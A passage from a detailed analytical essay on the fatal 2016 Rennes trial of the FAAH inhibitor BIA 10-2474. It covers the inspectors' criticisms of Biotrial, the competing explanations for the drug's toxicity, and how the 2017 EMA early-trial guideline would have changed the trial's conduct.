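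In its written reply of February 2016, Biotrial argued that French medical rules oblige the hospital to inform the referring doctor, and that no rule obliges that doctor to ask. It added that emergency departments do not give medical information to callers they cannot identify. It also said that the hospital had offered to send the man back, which suggested that he was not very ill, and that a call before eight would have changed nothing because his condition became alarming only later.

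The last of these deserves the most attention, since the inspectors' own evidence partly supports it. They write that his condition worsened in the early morning, and cite a fall from 14 to 8 in his score on the Glasgow coma scale, which runs from 15 (fully alert) down to 3. But the hospital recorded the 14 at 5.12 a.m. and the 8 at 9.56 a.m., nearly two hours after the capsules were given. These figures don't show how much of the fall had happened by eight o'clock.

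Still, if Biotrial had called the hospital at 7.45, it would have learned that the man was no better after ten hours there, that a neurology trainee was on the way back to see him and that he was still waiting for an urgent MRI. That was ample reason to delay the next dose. The volunteers had nothing to gain from the drug, and a delay of a few hours would have done the trial very little harm. If Biotrial had only waited for a doctor to call back, it would have heard about the stroke at ten.

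The offer to send him back is weaker evidence than Biotrial suggests, because its own doctor had turned it down on the grounds that the man needed closer monitoring. Until the stroke, Biotrial classed his illness as an ordinary adverse event with no reasonable link to the drug, but that does not help its case, because it had already written to the hospital that a link was possible. Biotrial also argued that continuing was normal because the trial was meant to find the dose that caused the first poorly tolerated effects, but it had quite possibly found that dose by Sunday evening.

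The hospital made mistakes too. Biotrial had sent the hospital a summary of the trial in July 2015, but the intensive care unit's office had filed it, and the emergency doctors had no information about the drug that Sunday night. The inspectors wanted the hospital to correct this, but did not think it excused Biotrial.

### What the other volunteers knew

The volunteers had been promised in their information letter that they would be told of any significant news that might affect their willingness to continue. On the Monday morning, staff told them nothing about the condition of the man in hospital and did not ask whether they still consented. D'Autume and Duhamel considered this a second major failing and thought Biotrial should have asked for fresh consent even if the man had been stable.

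Biotrial answered that the other volunteers slept in the same room, knew that the sick man had gone to hospital and must have heard the doctor explain that the tests were meant to show whether the drug was responsible. It also said that no law requires fresh consent after every adverse event. It argued that if staff had passed on unverified news, the volunteers might have left the centre and gone unmonitored.

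The last argument fails because at 5.30 p.m. that same day Biotrial told the volunteers that it was stopping the drug and that they would stay for observation, and they stayed. It could have made the same offer at eight that morning. The volunteers may well have guessed that a roommate was ill, but that was no substitute for a doctor telling them they could refuse the next capsule. One survivor later asked the newspaper Le Maine Libre why the volunteers had taken the drug for another day, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique Rennes, une des victimes parle*.

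### Telling the regulator

The inspectors' third complaint was that Bial and Biotrial should have told ANSM, the French medicines agency, as soon as the drug was stopped on Monday afternoon. French law requires a sponsor to report a new fact that could endanger participants "without delay", but gives no number of hours. The inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel, held that stopping the drug was itself such a fact. For an unexpected reaction that kills or threatens life, the limit is seven days.

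The two sides also disagree about when Biotrial first notified ANSM. ANSM's chronology gives the date as 14 January. Biotrial says it sent a first email at 4.31 p.m. on 13 January and a fuller one the next afternoon, and the inspectors' table also lists a message on the 13th. The delay was therefore two or three days, depending on whether the first email counts.

Biotrial replied that the halt was only a precaution, since a link with the drug did not become likely until more people fell ill on 13 January. This is hard to accept, because a hospital doctor had already told the principal investigator on Monday that the drug might be the cause. But the delay probably harmed nobody, as the cohort had stopped taking the drug by then. The inspectors gave this failing less weight than the other two. They were concerned that ANSM, not knowing of the danger, could not protect people in other trials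 of FAAH inhibitors.

Bial and Biotrial shared most tasks involving adverse events, and their contracts did not say who should report a new safety fact to the agency. The inspectors held both companies responsible for the reporting delay.

They also criticised Biotrial for not giving everyone in the cohort repeated, thorough neurological examinations after the halt, although one man was already gravely ill and the others had just taken another dose. This lapse may have mattered more to the volunteers. Other volunteers noticed the second man's symptoms before staff did.

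### What one dose fewer could have changed

Stopping dosing on Sunday evening could not have helped the first man, who had already taken his last dose. For the other five, it would have reduced the total dose from 300 to 250 mg.

Withholding the sixth dose might not have kept the other volunteers well. They would still have taken 250 mg over five days, exactly as much as the first man. Their illness may also have begun already, if the third volunteer's symptom of 8 January was part of it. The second man's symptoms came to light about 33 hours after his sixth dose. The drug's half-life was ten hours, so only about a tenth of that dose would have remained in his blood by then. An illness that appears so long after a dose could also have appeared after the fifth.

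But since one man had no symptoms after 300 mg, others may have had limits between 250 and 300 mg. The sixth dose would then have made them ill, and it could have worsened the damage in anyone already affected. One person stopped at 250 mg and five stopped at 300 mg, which is too few to tell how often this happened. The decision to continue was wrong whether or not the sixth dose changed the outcome, because the risk was obvious and there was almost no benefit.

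Every volunteer on the drug started on the same day, so they had all taken the same amount when the first man fell ill. A quick halt would have protected the others much better if they had started later. If the rest of the cohort had begun two days after him, they would have taken three doses, or 150 mg, by then. Biotrial told the inspectors that repeated-dose trials never stagger volunteers in this way, and that European guidance recommended it only for the first dose of high-risk drugs.

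### Sanctions and court proceedings

The health minister, Marisol Touraine, presented the inspectors' first findings in February 2016. She described the failings as poor crisis management and said the inspectors did not think they justified suspending Biotrial's licence, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique de Rennes, 3 manquements majeurs de Biotrial selon l'IGAS*. But after the final report in May, she gave Biotrial a month to produce an action plan or lose its authorisation for phase 1 trials. Biotrial rejected the conclusions and complained that the inspectors had not given it a fair hearing and had tried to put pressure on people, as Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action* reports.

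The public health section of the Paris prosecutor's office opened a preliminary criminal inquiry on 15 January 2016. On 14 June the prosecutor announced a full judicial investigation for involuntary manslaughter, which would also examine whether the surviving volunteers were victims of involuntary injury. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique de Rennes, une information judiciaire ouverte par le parquet* explains that the investigation was "against X", the French formula for a case that does not yet name a suspect. Biotrial said it was ready to cooperate.

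The prosecutor said that day that, according to early findings, the capsules held no other substance and the animal studies did not seem to have foreshadowed what happened to the volunteers, as reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques de Rennes, le patient décédé avait une pathologie endocrânienne occulte*. If those findings hold, a criminal case would have to rest more on how the companies ran the trial than on the decision to begin it. As of late 2026, it is uncertain whether the investigation has led to charges or a trial, or whether the volunteers or the dead man's family have brought civil claims.

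## Finding out why the harm appeared so suddenly

BIA 10-2474 caused the illnesses in Rennes, but nobody has shown how. The best guess is that 50 mg a day disabled proteins in the brain other than FAAH, and that the damage built up over several doses. Laboratory studies have found some candidate proteins, but no one has linked any of them to the illnesses.

A good explanation has to fit four facts:

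- people fell ill after about five days of dosing
- a single dose of 100 mg did no serious harm
- animals on much higher doses had no matching illness
- people who took other FAAH inhibitors had none either.

### Causes the experts ruled out

The ANSM experts began by asking why only one of the 14 groups given the drug fell ill. They considered three possible reasons: a mistake with that group's capsules, something its members had in common, or the total amount of drug they had taken.

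Investigating a possible dosing error was outside the experts' remit, but they thought one very unlikely. Phase 1 centres check doses closely, and the capsules held the same substance that the animals had received. Later tests showed that it was very pure.

Infection was worth considering because the volunteers lived and ate together, and one rare form of listeriosis, a food-borne infection, damages the same parts of the brain. The experts objected that the infection would have had to strike only people on the drug. That could have happened by chance, though. If five of the eight volunteers had fallen ill at random, both people on placebo would have stayed well about one time in nine. The symptoms and scans are stronger evidence against infection, because neither fitted listeriosis.

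The experts also doubted that the drug had reacted with a food, a medicine or a recreational drug. Such a reaction would explain the harm only if all six people had taken the same thing and nobody in the earlier cohorts had, yet the six were aged 27 to 49 and had very different profiles. One suggestion was Christmas chocolate, which contains only a little anandamide. Cannabis does not cause acute brain damage of this kind even at very high doses. The experts still could not entirely exclude a food or drink that changed how the body broke down BIA 10-2474.

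That left shared genes. The experts took the example of an inherited difference in FAAH that they said 38% of people carry. The chance that exactly five people in a cohort of six would carry it is

6 × 0.38⁵ × 0.62 ≈ 0.03

The chance that all six volunteers would carry a form found in 38% of people is 0.38⁶, or about 0.003. For a low-activity form reportedly found in only 5% of people, the chance that five of the six would carry it is about 1 in 560,000.

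This rules out a rare trait that all the sick volunteers happened to share. A very common trait could easily turn up in five people out of six, but then many of the earlier volunteers would have had it too. Even at a frequency of 38%, about 32 of those 84 people would have had it, and they stayed well. Genes may have affected how ill each person became, but they do not explain why only one cohort fell ill.

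The experts went too far in concluding that only the cumulative dose could be responsible. The 50 mg cohort also took a higher daily dose than any other repeated-dose cohort, and the experts' list of three reasons left out the daily dose.

### Why blocking FAAH was probably not the cause

The drug blocked nearly all FAAH at 5 mg, and people who took four times that dose for ten days suffered no serious harm. Researchers have also given animals large amounts of anandamide without causing this kind of damage. Mallet and colleagues add that mice bred without FAAH thrive and behave normally.

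When FAAH is blocked, other enzymes turn some of the anandamide into substances that can narrow blood vessels in the brain. This might explain the harm, but the same thing should happen with every drug that blocks FAAH, and the other inhibitors have not caused this illness.

The FDA reviewed the safety data with information from the European and French agencies. It found that BIA 10-2474 had a "unique toxicity" that did not extend to other FAAH inhibitors, according to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474...*. The finding, as reported there, does not include a mechanism for the toxicity.

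Later trials support the FDA. In two of them, about 225 people took 4 mg of Pfizer's PF-04457845 a day for 8 or 12 weeks. The May 2026 review *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* lists a few serious adverse events in these trials, including a seizure in someone on a much lower dose. It lists no brain microbleeds with any other FAAH inhibitor. Trials of this size could miss a rare injury, but not one that affects five people in six.

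### How the drug attaches to enzymes

Serine hydrolases such as FAAH use a reactive amino acid called serine to cut other molecules apart. When BIA 10-2474 reaches FAAH, the serine attacks a carbon atom in the drug and the drug splits. One part stays attached to the serine and disables the enzyme, while the other, called the leaving group, drifts away.

The ANSM experts were left with two main explanations and could not choose between them. The drug might have disabled other serine hydrolases in the brain, or its leaving group might have caused the damage.

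Activity-based protein profiling can test the first idea. Researchers treat cells with a drug, break the cells open and add a probe that attaches to the active serine of almost any working serine hydrolase, unless the drug already occupies that serine. If the probe carries a fluorescent tag, the researchers separate the proteins by size in a gel, where each working enzyme appears as a glowing band. A band that fades after treatment belongs to an enzyme that the drug has disabled. If the tag is biotin, they can pull the labelled enzymes out of the mixture and identify them with a mass spectrometer.

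The method was available long before the trial. The review *Biocompatible Chemistry* credits the chemist Benjamin Cravatt with naming it in 1999, when he used it to study serine hydrolases. The ANSM experts thought such screening would probably have given Bial useful information.

### What van Esbroeck and colleagues found

Cravatt and other researchers applied the method to BIA 10-2474 after the accident. *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins...* (van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues, *Science*, 2017) compared the drug with Pfizer's PF-04457845. Two laboratories made BIA 10-2474 independently and got the same results with it.

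The main screen used human colon cancer cells, which contain a wide range of serine hydrolases. The team grew some of the cells on slightly heavier amino acids so that it could tell treated cells from untreated ones by mass spectrometry. An enzyme counted as a target if the drug cut its labelling by more than half.

At 0.2 micromolar (µM), both drugs were fairly selective for FAAH. At 10 and 50 µM, Pfizer's drug still hit only one other major target among the roughly 60 that the team measured, a related enzyme called FAAH2. BIA 10-2474 hit FAAH2 and at least seven other targets, several of which process fats. The 50 mg cohort's average peak on the first day was about 2.2 µM, between the 0.2 µM at which the drug looked selective and the higher concentrations at which it did not.

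The team then put individual human enzymes into kidney-derived cells and measured the concentration of each drug that blocked half of the enzyme's activity. The last column gives the 50 mg cohort's peak concentration divided by that concentration, so a figure above 1 means the peak was high enough to block at least half.

| Enzyme | BIA 10-2474 (µM) | PF-04457845 (µM) | 50 mg cohort's peak ÷ BIA 10-2474 figure |
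|---|---|---|---|
| FAAH | 0.049 | 0.011 | 45 |
| ABHD6 | 0.081 | more than 10 | 27 |
| FAAH2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 6 |
| CES2 | 2.0 | more than 10 | 1.1 |
| ABHD11 | more than 10 | more than 10 | less than 0.3 |
| PNPLA6 | 11 | more than 50 | 0.2 |

The ratios are rough because the cells were exposed to the drug for four hours (24 hours for PNPLA6), and because some of the drug in a person's blood may be bound to proteins and unable to reach enzymes.

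Bial had reported that it took 50 to 100 times as much of the drug to affect the other enzymes it tested as to affect its intended target. For ABHD6, a serine hydrolase Bial had not tested, it took less than twice as much in living cells. The team also confirmed that the drug blocks ABHD6 in brain tissue from three men who had died of unrelated causes.

Finally, the team grew human nerve cells from stem cells and exposed them to each drug for 48 hours at about 20 times its peak concentration in people. BIA 10-2474 changed the levels of 54 of the 161 fats they measured. Pfizer's drug changed fewer, and most of those changes were the expected rises in anandamide and similar molecules. Using the same multiple for both drugs made the comparison fair, but no volunteer's blood came near that concentration. The statistical cut-off was also lenient, so up to a quarter of the 54 changes could be false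 positives.

Van Esbroeck and colleagues wrote that they could not tell from their data whether any of these enzymes caused the harm, and that the drug might also have acted on proteins their method does not detect.

### Whether one of these enzymes fits the illness

ABHD6 is the most sensitive of the new targets, but it poorly explains a threshold between 20 and 50 mg. By the tenth day, the 20 mg cohort's peak drug concentration was about 1.3 µM, or 16 times the concentration that blocks half of ABHD6. The enzyme was probably mostly blocked in those six people too, and they stayed well. Rocha and colleagues also think ABHD6 and the carboxylesterases, the group that includes CES2, are unlikely causes.

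PNPLA6 is more interesting because it helps to maintain the long fibres of nerve cells, and inherited faults in its gene cause several diseases in which nerves degenerate. Some organophosphate pesticides block it and damage nerves. Van Esbroeck (2019) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Activity-based protein profiling in drug-discovery*, that chickens exposed to organophosphates develop nerve damage only when more than 70% of their PNPLA6 is blocked. Rodents are less sensitive to this damage than people. She finds the resemblance to Rennes remarkable in the threshold, the timing, the species difference and the parts of the brain affected.

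Rocha and colleagues disagree for three reasons. The drug blocks PNPLA6 only at concentrations higher than those in the volunteers. In Bial's toxicology studies, animals whose PNPLA6 was blocked showed no sign of nerve damage that Bial linked to the blocking. They also say the symptoms of PNPLA6 poisoning are unlike those in Rennes.

The objection about symptoms is good. The classic delayed illness from organophosphates usually begins one to several weeks after exposure, with numbness and weakness in the legs, but the Rennes volunteers had headaches, confusion and loss of coordination within a week. The objection about animals is weaker if the animals were rodents, which are less sensitive. The objection about concentration depends on whether the effect added up from day to day and on how much of the drug was in the brain.

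### How the harm could build up over five days

Van Esbroeck and colleagues found strong evidence that BIA 10-2474 binds irreversibly to enzymes. A disabled enzyme stays disabled even after the drug has left the blood, until the cell makes a replacement, so each new dose can disable some of the enzyme that still works.

Suppose that a 50 mg dose disables 30% of the enzyme still working, and that cells replace a tenth of the missing enzyme before the next dose. Suppose also that a 100 mg dose acts like two 50 mg doses taken at once. By the same rule, a 20 mg dose disables 13%.

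| Doses taken | Enzyme disabled after the last dose |
|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 51% |
| 20 mg a day for 10 days | 55% |
| 50 mg a day for 4 days | 68% |
| 50 mg a day for 5 days | 73% |
| 50 mg a day for 6 days | 76% |

If harm begins at 70% loss of the enzyme, only the 50 mg cohort reaches that level, on the fifth day. The assumptions are guesses chosen to fit the trial, so the match is not evidence for them. But the example shows that a drug can suddenly do harm on the fifth day even if none of it builds up in the body. This model also differs from a simple limit on the cumulative dose, because someone could take 20 mg a day indefinitely and never lose more than about 61% of the enzyme.

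PNPLA6 would fit this pattern only if the drug was roughly four times as concentrated in the brain as in the blood. To lose 30% of their PNPLA6 in a day, cells would need constant exposure to about 4.7 µM of the drug, but the 50 mg cohort's blood averaged about 1.1 µM on the first day.

The ANSM experts thought the drug had probably accumulated gradually in the brain. They cited studies in which a radioactively labelled version spread readily into tissue, and what they called a very large volume of distribution. This is the volume of fluid needed to hold all the drug in the body at the concentration found in the blood, and it is large when most of the drug is in tissue.

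The volunteers' results give this little support. The average volume in the repeated-dose cohorts was 56 to 69 litres, which is not very large compared with the about 40 litres of water in an adult's body. It also barely changed between the first and tenth days, when it should have grown if more and more of the drug was moving into tissue. However, the brain makes up only about 2% of body weight, so the drug's concentration there could be four times that in the blood without much effect on the total volume.

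In cell experiments, the drug was about 150 times more potent against FAAH in living cells than in broken-open ones, and van Esbroeck and colleagues suggest that it may accumulate inside cells. Part of the difference could be due to exposure time, since the living cells had four hours with the drug and the broken ones had 30 minutes. The PNPLA6 figure comes from living cells, so it already includes any accumulation. Rocha and colleagues see little evidence of accumulation in people or animals. Neither side can settle the question without measurements from the volunteers' brains.

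### The leaving group and the breakdown products

The ANSM experts suggested that the leaving group could stick to brain proteins or disturb enzymes that help keep blood vessels open. Other FAAH inhibitors do not have this group in the same position, which would explain why they are safe. But the experts cited no experiment in which the leaving group harmed brain tissue.

The number of fragments is also a problem for this idea. The drug releases one fragment for each molecule of FAAH it disables, so once nearly all the FAAH is blocked, most further fragments must come from reactions with something else. This could happen, since Van Esbroeck and colleagues found that BIA 10-2474 reacts with methanol faster than Pfizer's drug does, which suggests that it is generally more reactive. But then this explanation, like the first, relies on the drug reacting with molecules other than FAAH.

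The experts thought the drug's known breakdown products were less likely causes, because the volunteers' blood contained so little of them. Animals also made these products in similarly small amounts, so the products do not explain why people fell ill and animals did not. However, one of them, BIA 10-2639, blocks ABHD6 as strongly as the drug itself and CES2 about three times as strongly. A product that left the body slowly could also have built up in the brain over five days.

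### Damage to blood vessels

Rocha and colleagues want researchers to examine the brain's blood vessels more closely. They compare the symptoms with those of several vascular disorders that drugs can trigger, and find posterior reversible encephalopathy syndrome, a brain swelling that often appears on both sides, particularly interesting. They acknowledge that the scans were not typical of most of these disorders and that ultrasound showed no narrowing of the brain's arteries.

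They also wrongly say that everyone in the 50 mg cohort had microbleeds. ANSM describes them in only four of the six people given the drug.

The ANSM experts thought the damage was unlikely to have begun in small blood vessels, because its locations were so unusual. They considered a toxic or metabolic cause more likely, although they wrote earlier in their report that the way the symptoms progressed hardly fits such a cause.

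Vessel damage may well have been part of the illness, but it isn't an alternative to the other explanations, because something still had to injure the vessels. PNPLA6 is abundant in the cells that line blood vessels, according to van Esbroeck, and mouse embryos without it die with defective vessels. The leaving group could also have acted on vessels. Rocha and colleagues mention an immune reaction to enzymes that had the drug attached as another possible trigger, but say there is no evidence for it.

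### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Harm after about five days | No harm from 100 mg once | No matching illness in animals | None with other FAAH inhibitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked FAAH or excess anandamide | No, since ten days at 20 mg did no harm | Yes, if harm takes days | No | No |
| ABHD6 | No, for the same reason | Yes, if harm takes days | Partly, since the human enzyme is more sensitive than the mouse one | Yes |
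| PNPLA6 | Yes, if enough drug reached the brain | Yes, if losses add up | Partly, since rodents are less sensitive | Yes |
| Leaving group | Only if it or its damage builds up | Only if it or its damage builds up | No | Yes |
| Breakdown product | Yes, if it lasts long enough | Yes, if it lasts long enough | No | Yes |
| Blood-vessel damage | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger |

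An off-target effect that grows with each dose is the best explanation, but no single enzyme fits the evidence well. PNPLA6 matches more of the four facts than ABHD6, but that explanation requires a high concentration of the drug in the brain and does not match the symptoms well. The drug may also have harmed people by blocking several enzymes at once, which would be harder to detect.

The animal results are the hardest to explain. Monkeys tolerated about six times the volunteers' exposure, and the greater resistance of rodents doesn't explain why. The ANSM experts could only say that species sometimes differ, as they seemed to in how much of the drug was needed to block FAAH.

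### The evidence that outsiders have not seen

In 2022, Rocha and colleagues wrote that blood samples, brain scans and autopsy material were still unavailable because of the French legal proceedings. The same issue of the journal carried an editorial, *Some Lessons are Clear but Important Questions Remain Unanswered*, by Peck, Holstein and van der Graaf (2022). The journal had asked to publish the investigator's brochure alongside Bial's paper, but was told that the legal review made this impossible. Bial provided a list of its published animal studies instead.

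It is unclear whether any of this material has since become public. The May 2026 review mentions no autopsy or tissue results, still calls the mechanism conjectural, and says the role of the other fat-processing enzymes is unconfirmed.

Brain tissue from the man who died would be the most useful. Under a microscope, pathologists might see whether the damage began in nerve cells or in blood vessels. Almost none of the drug would have been left, since he died a week after his last dose, but a mass spectrometer might still find pieces of it attached to proteins. Activity-based profiling also works on tissue taken after death, and could show whether PNPLA6 or ABHD6 was unusually inactive in the damaged areas. The results would need careful interpretation, because he was brain dead for several days and some enzymes would have broken down or recovered in that time.

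Analysing the blood samples could show whether the people with the most drug in their blood became the most ill, a question Mallet and colleagues raised in 2016. A pattern among six people would be suggestive at best, but it would be telling if the man who died had an ordinary level and the volunteer without symptoms had a high one. The analysis might also reveal a breakdown product that nobody had looked for.

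The brochure is less likely to identify the cause, because Bial wrote it before anyone fell ill. It would mainly show what the company knew and told regulators. However, details of how the drug spread through animal tissue could help determine whether the drug accumulated.

Peck and colleagues complain that nobody had commissioned a systematic search for the mechanism. After the TGN1412 accident, experts appointed by the British government identified how the antibody had caused harm. American agencies and the sponsor did the same for fialuridine, a drug that killed five patients in a trial. Bial had little commercial reason to pay for such work on a drug it had abandoned, so Peck and colleagues suggest that all companies running trials in healthy volunteers could pay into a common fund. A fund would be sensible, but it would not be enough while researchers could not get the most useful samples.

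## Running the same trial under the revised European rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its guideline on early trials after the accident, although nobody knew how the drug had caused harm. Under the new rules, Bial would probably have stopped well below 50 mg a day, because 5 mg already blocked almost all FAAH. But stopping there would have depended on a FAAH test that did not work properly, and sponsors can justify exceptions to many of the rules.

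### What the EMA changed

The EMA wrote its first guideline after the TGN1412 accident of 2006. According to *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies*, these earlier rules centred on the starting dose and on single-dose trials. The draft, *Guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials* (2007), applied only to potentially high-risk products. Bial's drug did not count as high-risk, so the company could comply with a cautious first dose and very general promises about later ones.

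The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) took effect in February 2018 and covers the whole trial, including repeated doses. The agency's web page for the guideline, *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, still listed it as current in August 2026.

| Decision | What Bial and Biotrial did in Rennes | What the 2017 guideline recommends |
|---|---|---|
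| Highest dose | 100 mg, calculated from the rat NOAEL | A maximum exposure for each part of the trial, normally within the range where the drug has its intended effect |
| Step size | No limit for repeated doses | The protocol states the largest permitted increase |
| Data before the next step | Repeated-dose drug levels from two cohorts earlier, and no FAAH results | Safety results, drug levels and drug effects from the cohort just below |
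| Order of dosing | Two people went first in the lowest single-dose cohort | One person on the drug, with or without one on placebo, goes first in every cohort |
| Stopping | Four people with similar severe reactions halted dose increases | One serious reaction, or two severe ones in a cohort, halts dosing |

The EMA sets no numerical limit on step size. It advises sponsors to take smaller steps where harm may rise steeply with dose, and to consider how reliably doctors could detect side effects before they became serious or irreversible. The team should check the highest individual exposure in the cohort, not the average, against the maximum allowed.

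The EMA also rejects trials that raise the dose until healthy volunteers can no longer tolerate it. Biotrial had defended the sixth dose partly by arguing that the trial was meant to find the first poorly tolerated effects. A sponsor could not easily use that argument now.

These are recommendations. When the European Medicines Agency published the 2007 draft, it said that its guidelines are not binding and that sponsors may depart from them if they can support their approach.

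### The French experts' recommendations

The ANSM experts made six recommendations in April 2016, and the EMA's 2017 guideline most closely follows those on how to run a trial. It includes their advice to adjust doses to the drug levels and effects measured in volunteers, allowing for extreme values as well as averages. It also adopts their advice to dose each cohort only after seeing results from the one below, and to start volunteers on repeated doses at different times. The experts also wanted sponsors to avoid geometric dose sequences or reduce the ratio between doses near the top of the range, but the EMA left the choice of sequence open.

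The experts also wanted to make interviews and cognitive tests compulsory in trials of drugs that act on the brain. The EMA mentions a general neurological assessment and an interview only as examples of routine monitoring. It did not take up the experts' call for a debate on access to data from other early trials.

Their remaining recommendation was that sponsors should first show, over a wide range of doses, that a drug is reasonably likely to work in patients. The EMA asks for studies of how the drug acts, but sets no minimum for its likely benefit. Peck and colleagues think this was a missed chance to avoid the accident altogether. Several FAAH inhibitors had already failed in patients, possibly because even complete inhibition raised anandamide and related molecules too little to have much effect, as a computer model of Pfizer's drug had indicated. Nobody had explained how Bial's drug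 would avoid the same problem, so Peck and colleagues ask why anyone approved it for testing in people. This is a good question, since the volunteers had nothing to gain medically and only the drug's possible benefit to future patients could justify the trial.

### Where the dose increases would have stopped

Before the trial, the animal data suggested that complete FAAH inhibition in people would take 10 to 40 mg. Under the revised rules, Bial would therefore have had to justify any maximum dose above about 40 mg. That requirement alone might not have prevented the accident, because 40 mg a day for ten days adds up to 400 mg, well above the total the first man had taken when he fell ill.

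The results from volunteers would have mattered more. In the first cohort, 0.25 mg blocked about half of the volunteers' FAAH, although that dose was a fortieth of the lowest in the forecast. Under the 2017 guideline, such a large difference from the animal data may call for a change in the planned doses. By the fourth cohort, at 5 mg, inhibition was almost complete. A team that reviewed these results after each cohort would probably have stopped at 5 mg, or gone on to 10 or 20 mg to leave a margin for patients who clear the drug slowly.

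Peck and colleagues say the new rule limits doses to a small multiple of the dose that produces the maximum desired effect, but the guideline gives no multiple. Doses should normally stay within the effective range, though sponsors may exceed it if they have a scientific reason and the risk is acceptable. Bial could have argued that other companies had safely given doses far above those needed for full inhibition, and a regulator might have accepted this.

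The failed FAAH test is a bigger obstacle. The EMA allows no delay in safety data, but accepts that information on a drug's effects may be missing "in some cases". Bial might have asked for that exception. Cohen and colleagues think Bial should have paused the trial until the laboratory had fixed the test, and a strict reviewer would now demand the same.

The team could also have set a dose limit without the test. According to Cohen and colleagues, the drug fully blocked FAAH in monkeys at a peak blood concentration of about 100 nanograms per millilitre. Peck and colleagues recommend using such an estimate when nobody can measure the effect directly, and stopping at a small multiple of it. A dose of about 7 or 8 mg would have produced that concentration in the volunteers, so even a limit of four times the concentration would have allowed only about 30 mg a day. The 50 mg cohort's average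 peak on the first day was nearly seven times the monkey concentration. This method assumes that human and monkey FAAH are about equally sensitive to the drug, but it requires only the monkey results and the volunteers' drug levels, both of which Bial had.

### If the trial had still reached 20 mg a day

Suppose that Bial had won approval to go higher. The other rules would then have given the 50 mg cohort much less protection.

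One of the revised rules would have allowed the dose of 50 mg a day. Before a trial gives repeated doses, the EMA expects single doses to have already reached the same peak and daily exposure. In Rennes, a single dose of 100 mg had produced about twice the daily exposure expected at 50 mg a day.

The rule on step size would have required Bial to state its largest dose increase in advance. If the protocol had allowed only doubling, going from 20 to 50 mg would have needed a substantial amendment, which regulators must approve. But 40 mg a day might have harmed nearly as many people. A stated limit of a 2.5-fold increase would have allowed the step that Bial took.

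Regulators, ethics committees and companies in Germany have since agreed on a stricter reading. *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* (Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that sponsors thoroughly justify any increase above twofold once a dose is biologically active. This advice is sensible, but it is not a European rule. As first published, the paper presents a similar sentence as a quotation from the EMA guideline, which contains no such sentence.

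Bial would also have had to wait for the 20 mg cohort's results. The drug levels would probably have reassured the team, but the anandamide results would have been more useful. Anandamide had barely risen between 2.5 and 20 mg a day, so there was little reason to expect a greater effect from 50 mg. Waiting would have helped only if the team had treated a lack of further effect as a reason to stop.

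### Letting one person go first

A volunteer who takes the drug before the rest of the cohort is called a sentinel. In its basic form, the EMA's rule has the sentinel take a single dose, and staff watch for reactions before anyone else starts. This would not have revealed the toxicity in Rennes, where people fell ill only after several doses.

Regulators at a 2018 forum recommended giving the sentinel, the first person to take the drug, a head start of at least 24 to 48 hours, according to Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues (2019) in *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*. If the man who died had been the sentinel, with a 24-hour lead, the others would have taken four doses each, or 200 mg, when he became ill. But if staff had chosen the sentinel at random from the six people on the drug, the chance of choosing him would have been one in six. With anyone else as sentinel, he would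 have started a day later. Unless the sentinel fell ill first, the sentinel would have taken 300 mg by the time the trial stopped, and the other four would have taken 250 mg each.

A longer gap between the first person and the rest would have worked much better. If one person had finished the ten-day course before the others started, he would have had about a five in six chance of falling ill, in which case nobody else would have taken 50 mg. Waiting this long would add at least ten days to each cohort, or two months over the six planned cohorts. A sponsor could reasonably reserve the delay for doses above the useful range, where testing carries more risk for less benefit.

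### Halting after one serious illness

Under the 2017 guideline, dosing stops at once if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused. The first man's illness became serious when he went into hospital on the evening of 10 January, but the rule applies only if someone judges that the drug may have caused the illness. According to ANSM, Biotrial did not at first think a link was possible, although the documents published by d'Autume and Duhamel indicate that Biotrial told the hospital it was. If Biotrial had applied the rule that evening, the other five would not have taken their sixth dose the next morning.

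Peck and colleagues conclude that this rule would not have saved the man who died but could have prevented the other serious injuries. That benefit is uncertain because the rule would have stopped the other five at a total of 250 mg, the same total at which the first man fell ill. It would have spared only those who could tolerate more than that.

The EMA also wants sponsors to tell participants about a serious safety problem before their next dose. Even if Biotrial had seen no need to pause the trial, the other volunteers should have had a chance to refuse the capsule.

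A strict stopping rule can interrupt a trial because of a coincidence, which is the usual objection to it. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of trials at Pfizer's own centres. The 11,028 healthy volunteers who took a study drug had 34 serious adverse events (0.31%), none of them life-threatening. At that rate, a trial that gave a drug to 90 people, as in Rennes, would have about a 24% chance of at least one serious event. The EMA's rule counts only events that the drug may have caused, so it would halt fewer trials than this figure suggests. A halt can also be temporary, and the team can restart without a new approval if it meets conditions set in the protocol. Such interruptions seem a minor drawback compared with the benefit of protecting people who have no medical reason to take the drug.

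### Why a lower maximum dose is not enough

Peck and colleagues agree with Cohen and colleagues that a lower maximum dose would have prevented the injuries and the death in Rennes, but they add that a lower maximum cannot rule out a similar disaster while the mechanism remains unknown. Another drug might cause harm at or below the dose that gives the full intended effect, in which case a cap based on that effect would offer no protection.

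Even for BIA 10-2474, a lower cap might only have delayed the harm. Suppose people fall ill once they have taken about 250 mg in total, however slowly. Volunteers on 5 mg a day for ten days would have been safe, but patients taking the same dose in a later trial would have reached 250 mg on day 50. Trials of Pfizer's FAAH inhibitor lasted 8 or 12 weeks, so a similar trial of Bial's drug could have injured many more than five people.

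If the drug instead disabled an enzyme that cells steadily replace, a low daily dose might never have disabled enough of it to cause harm. A lower dose cap would then have protected patients for as long as they took the drug. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing the mechanism, or at least testing longer courses in stages.

### Objections, and what has changed since

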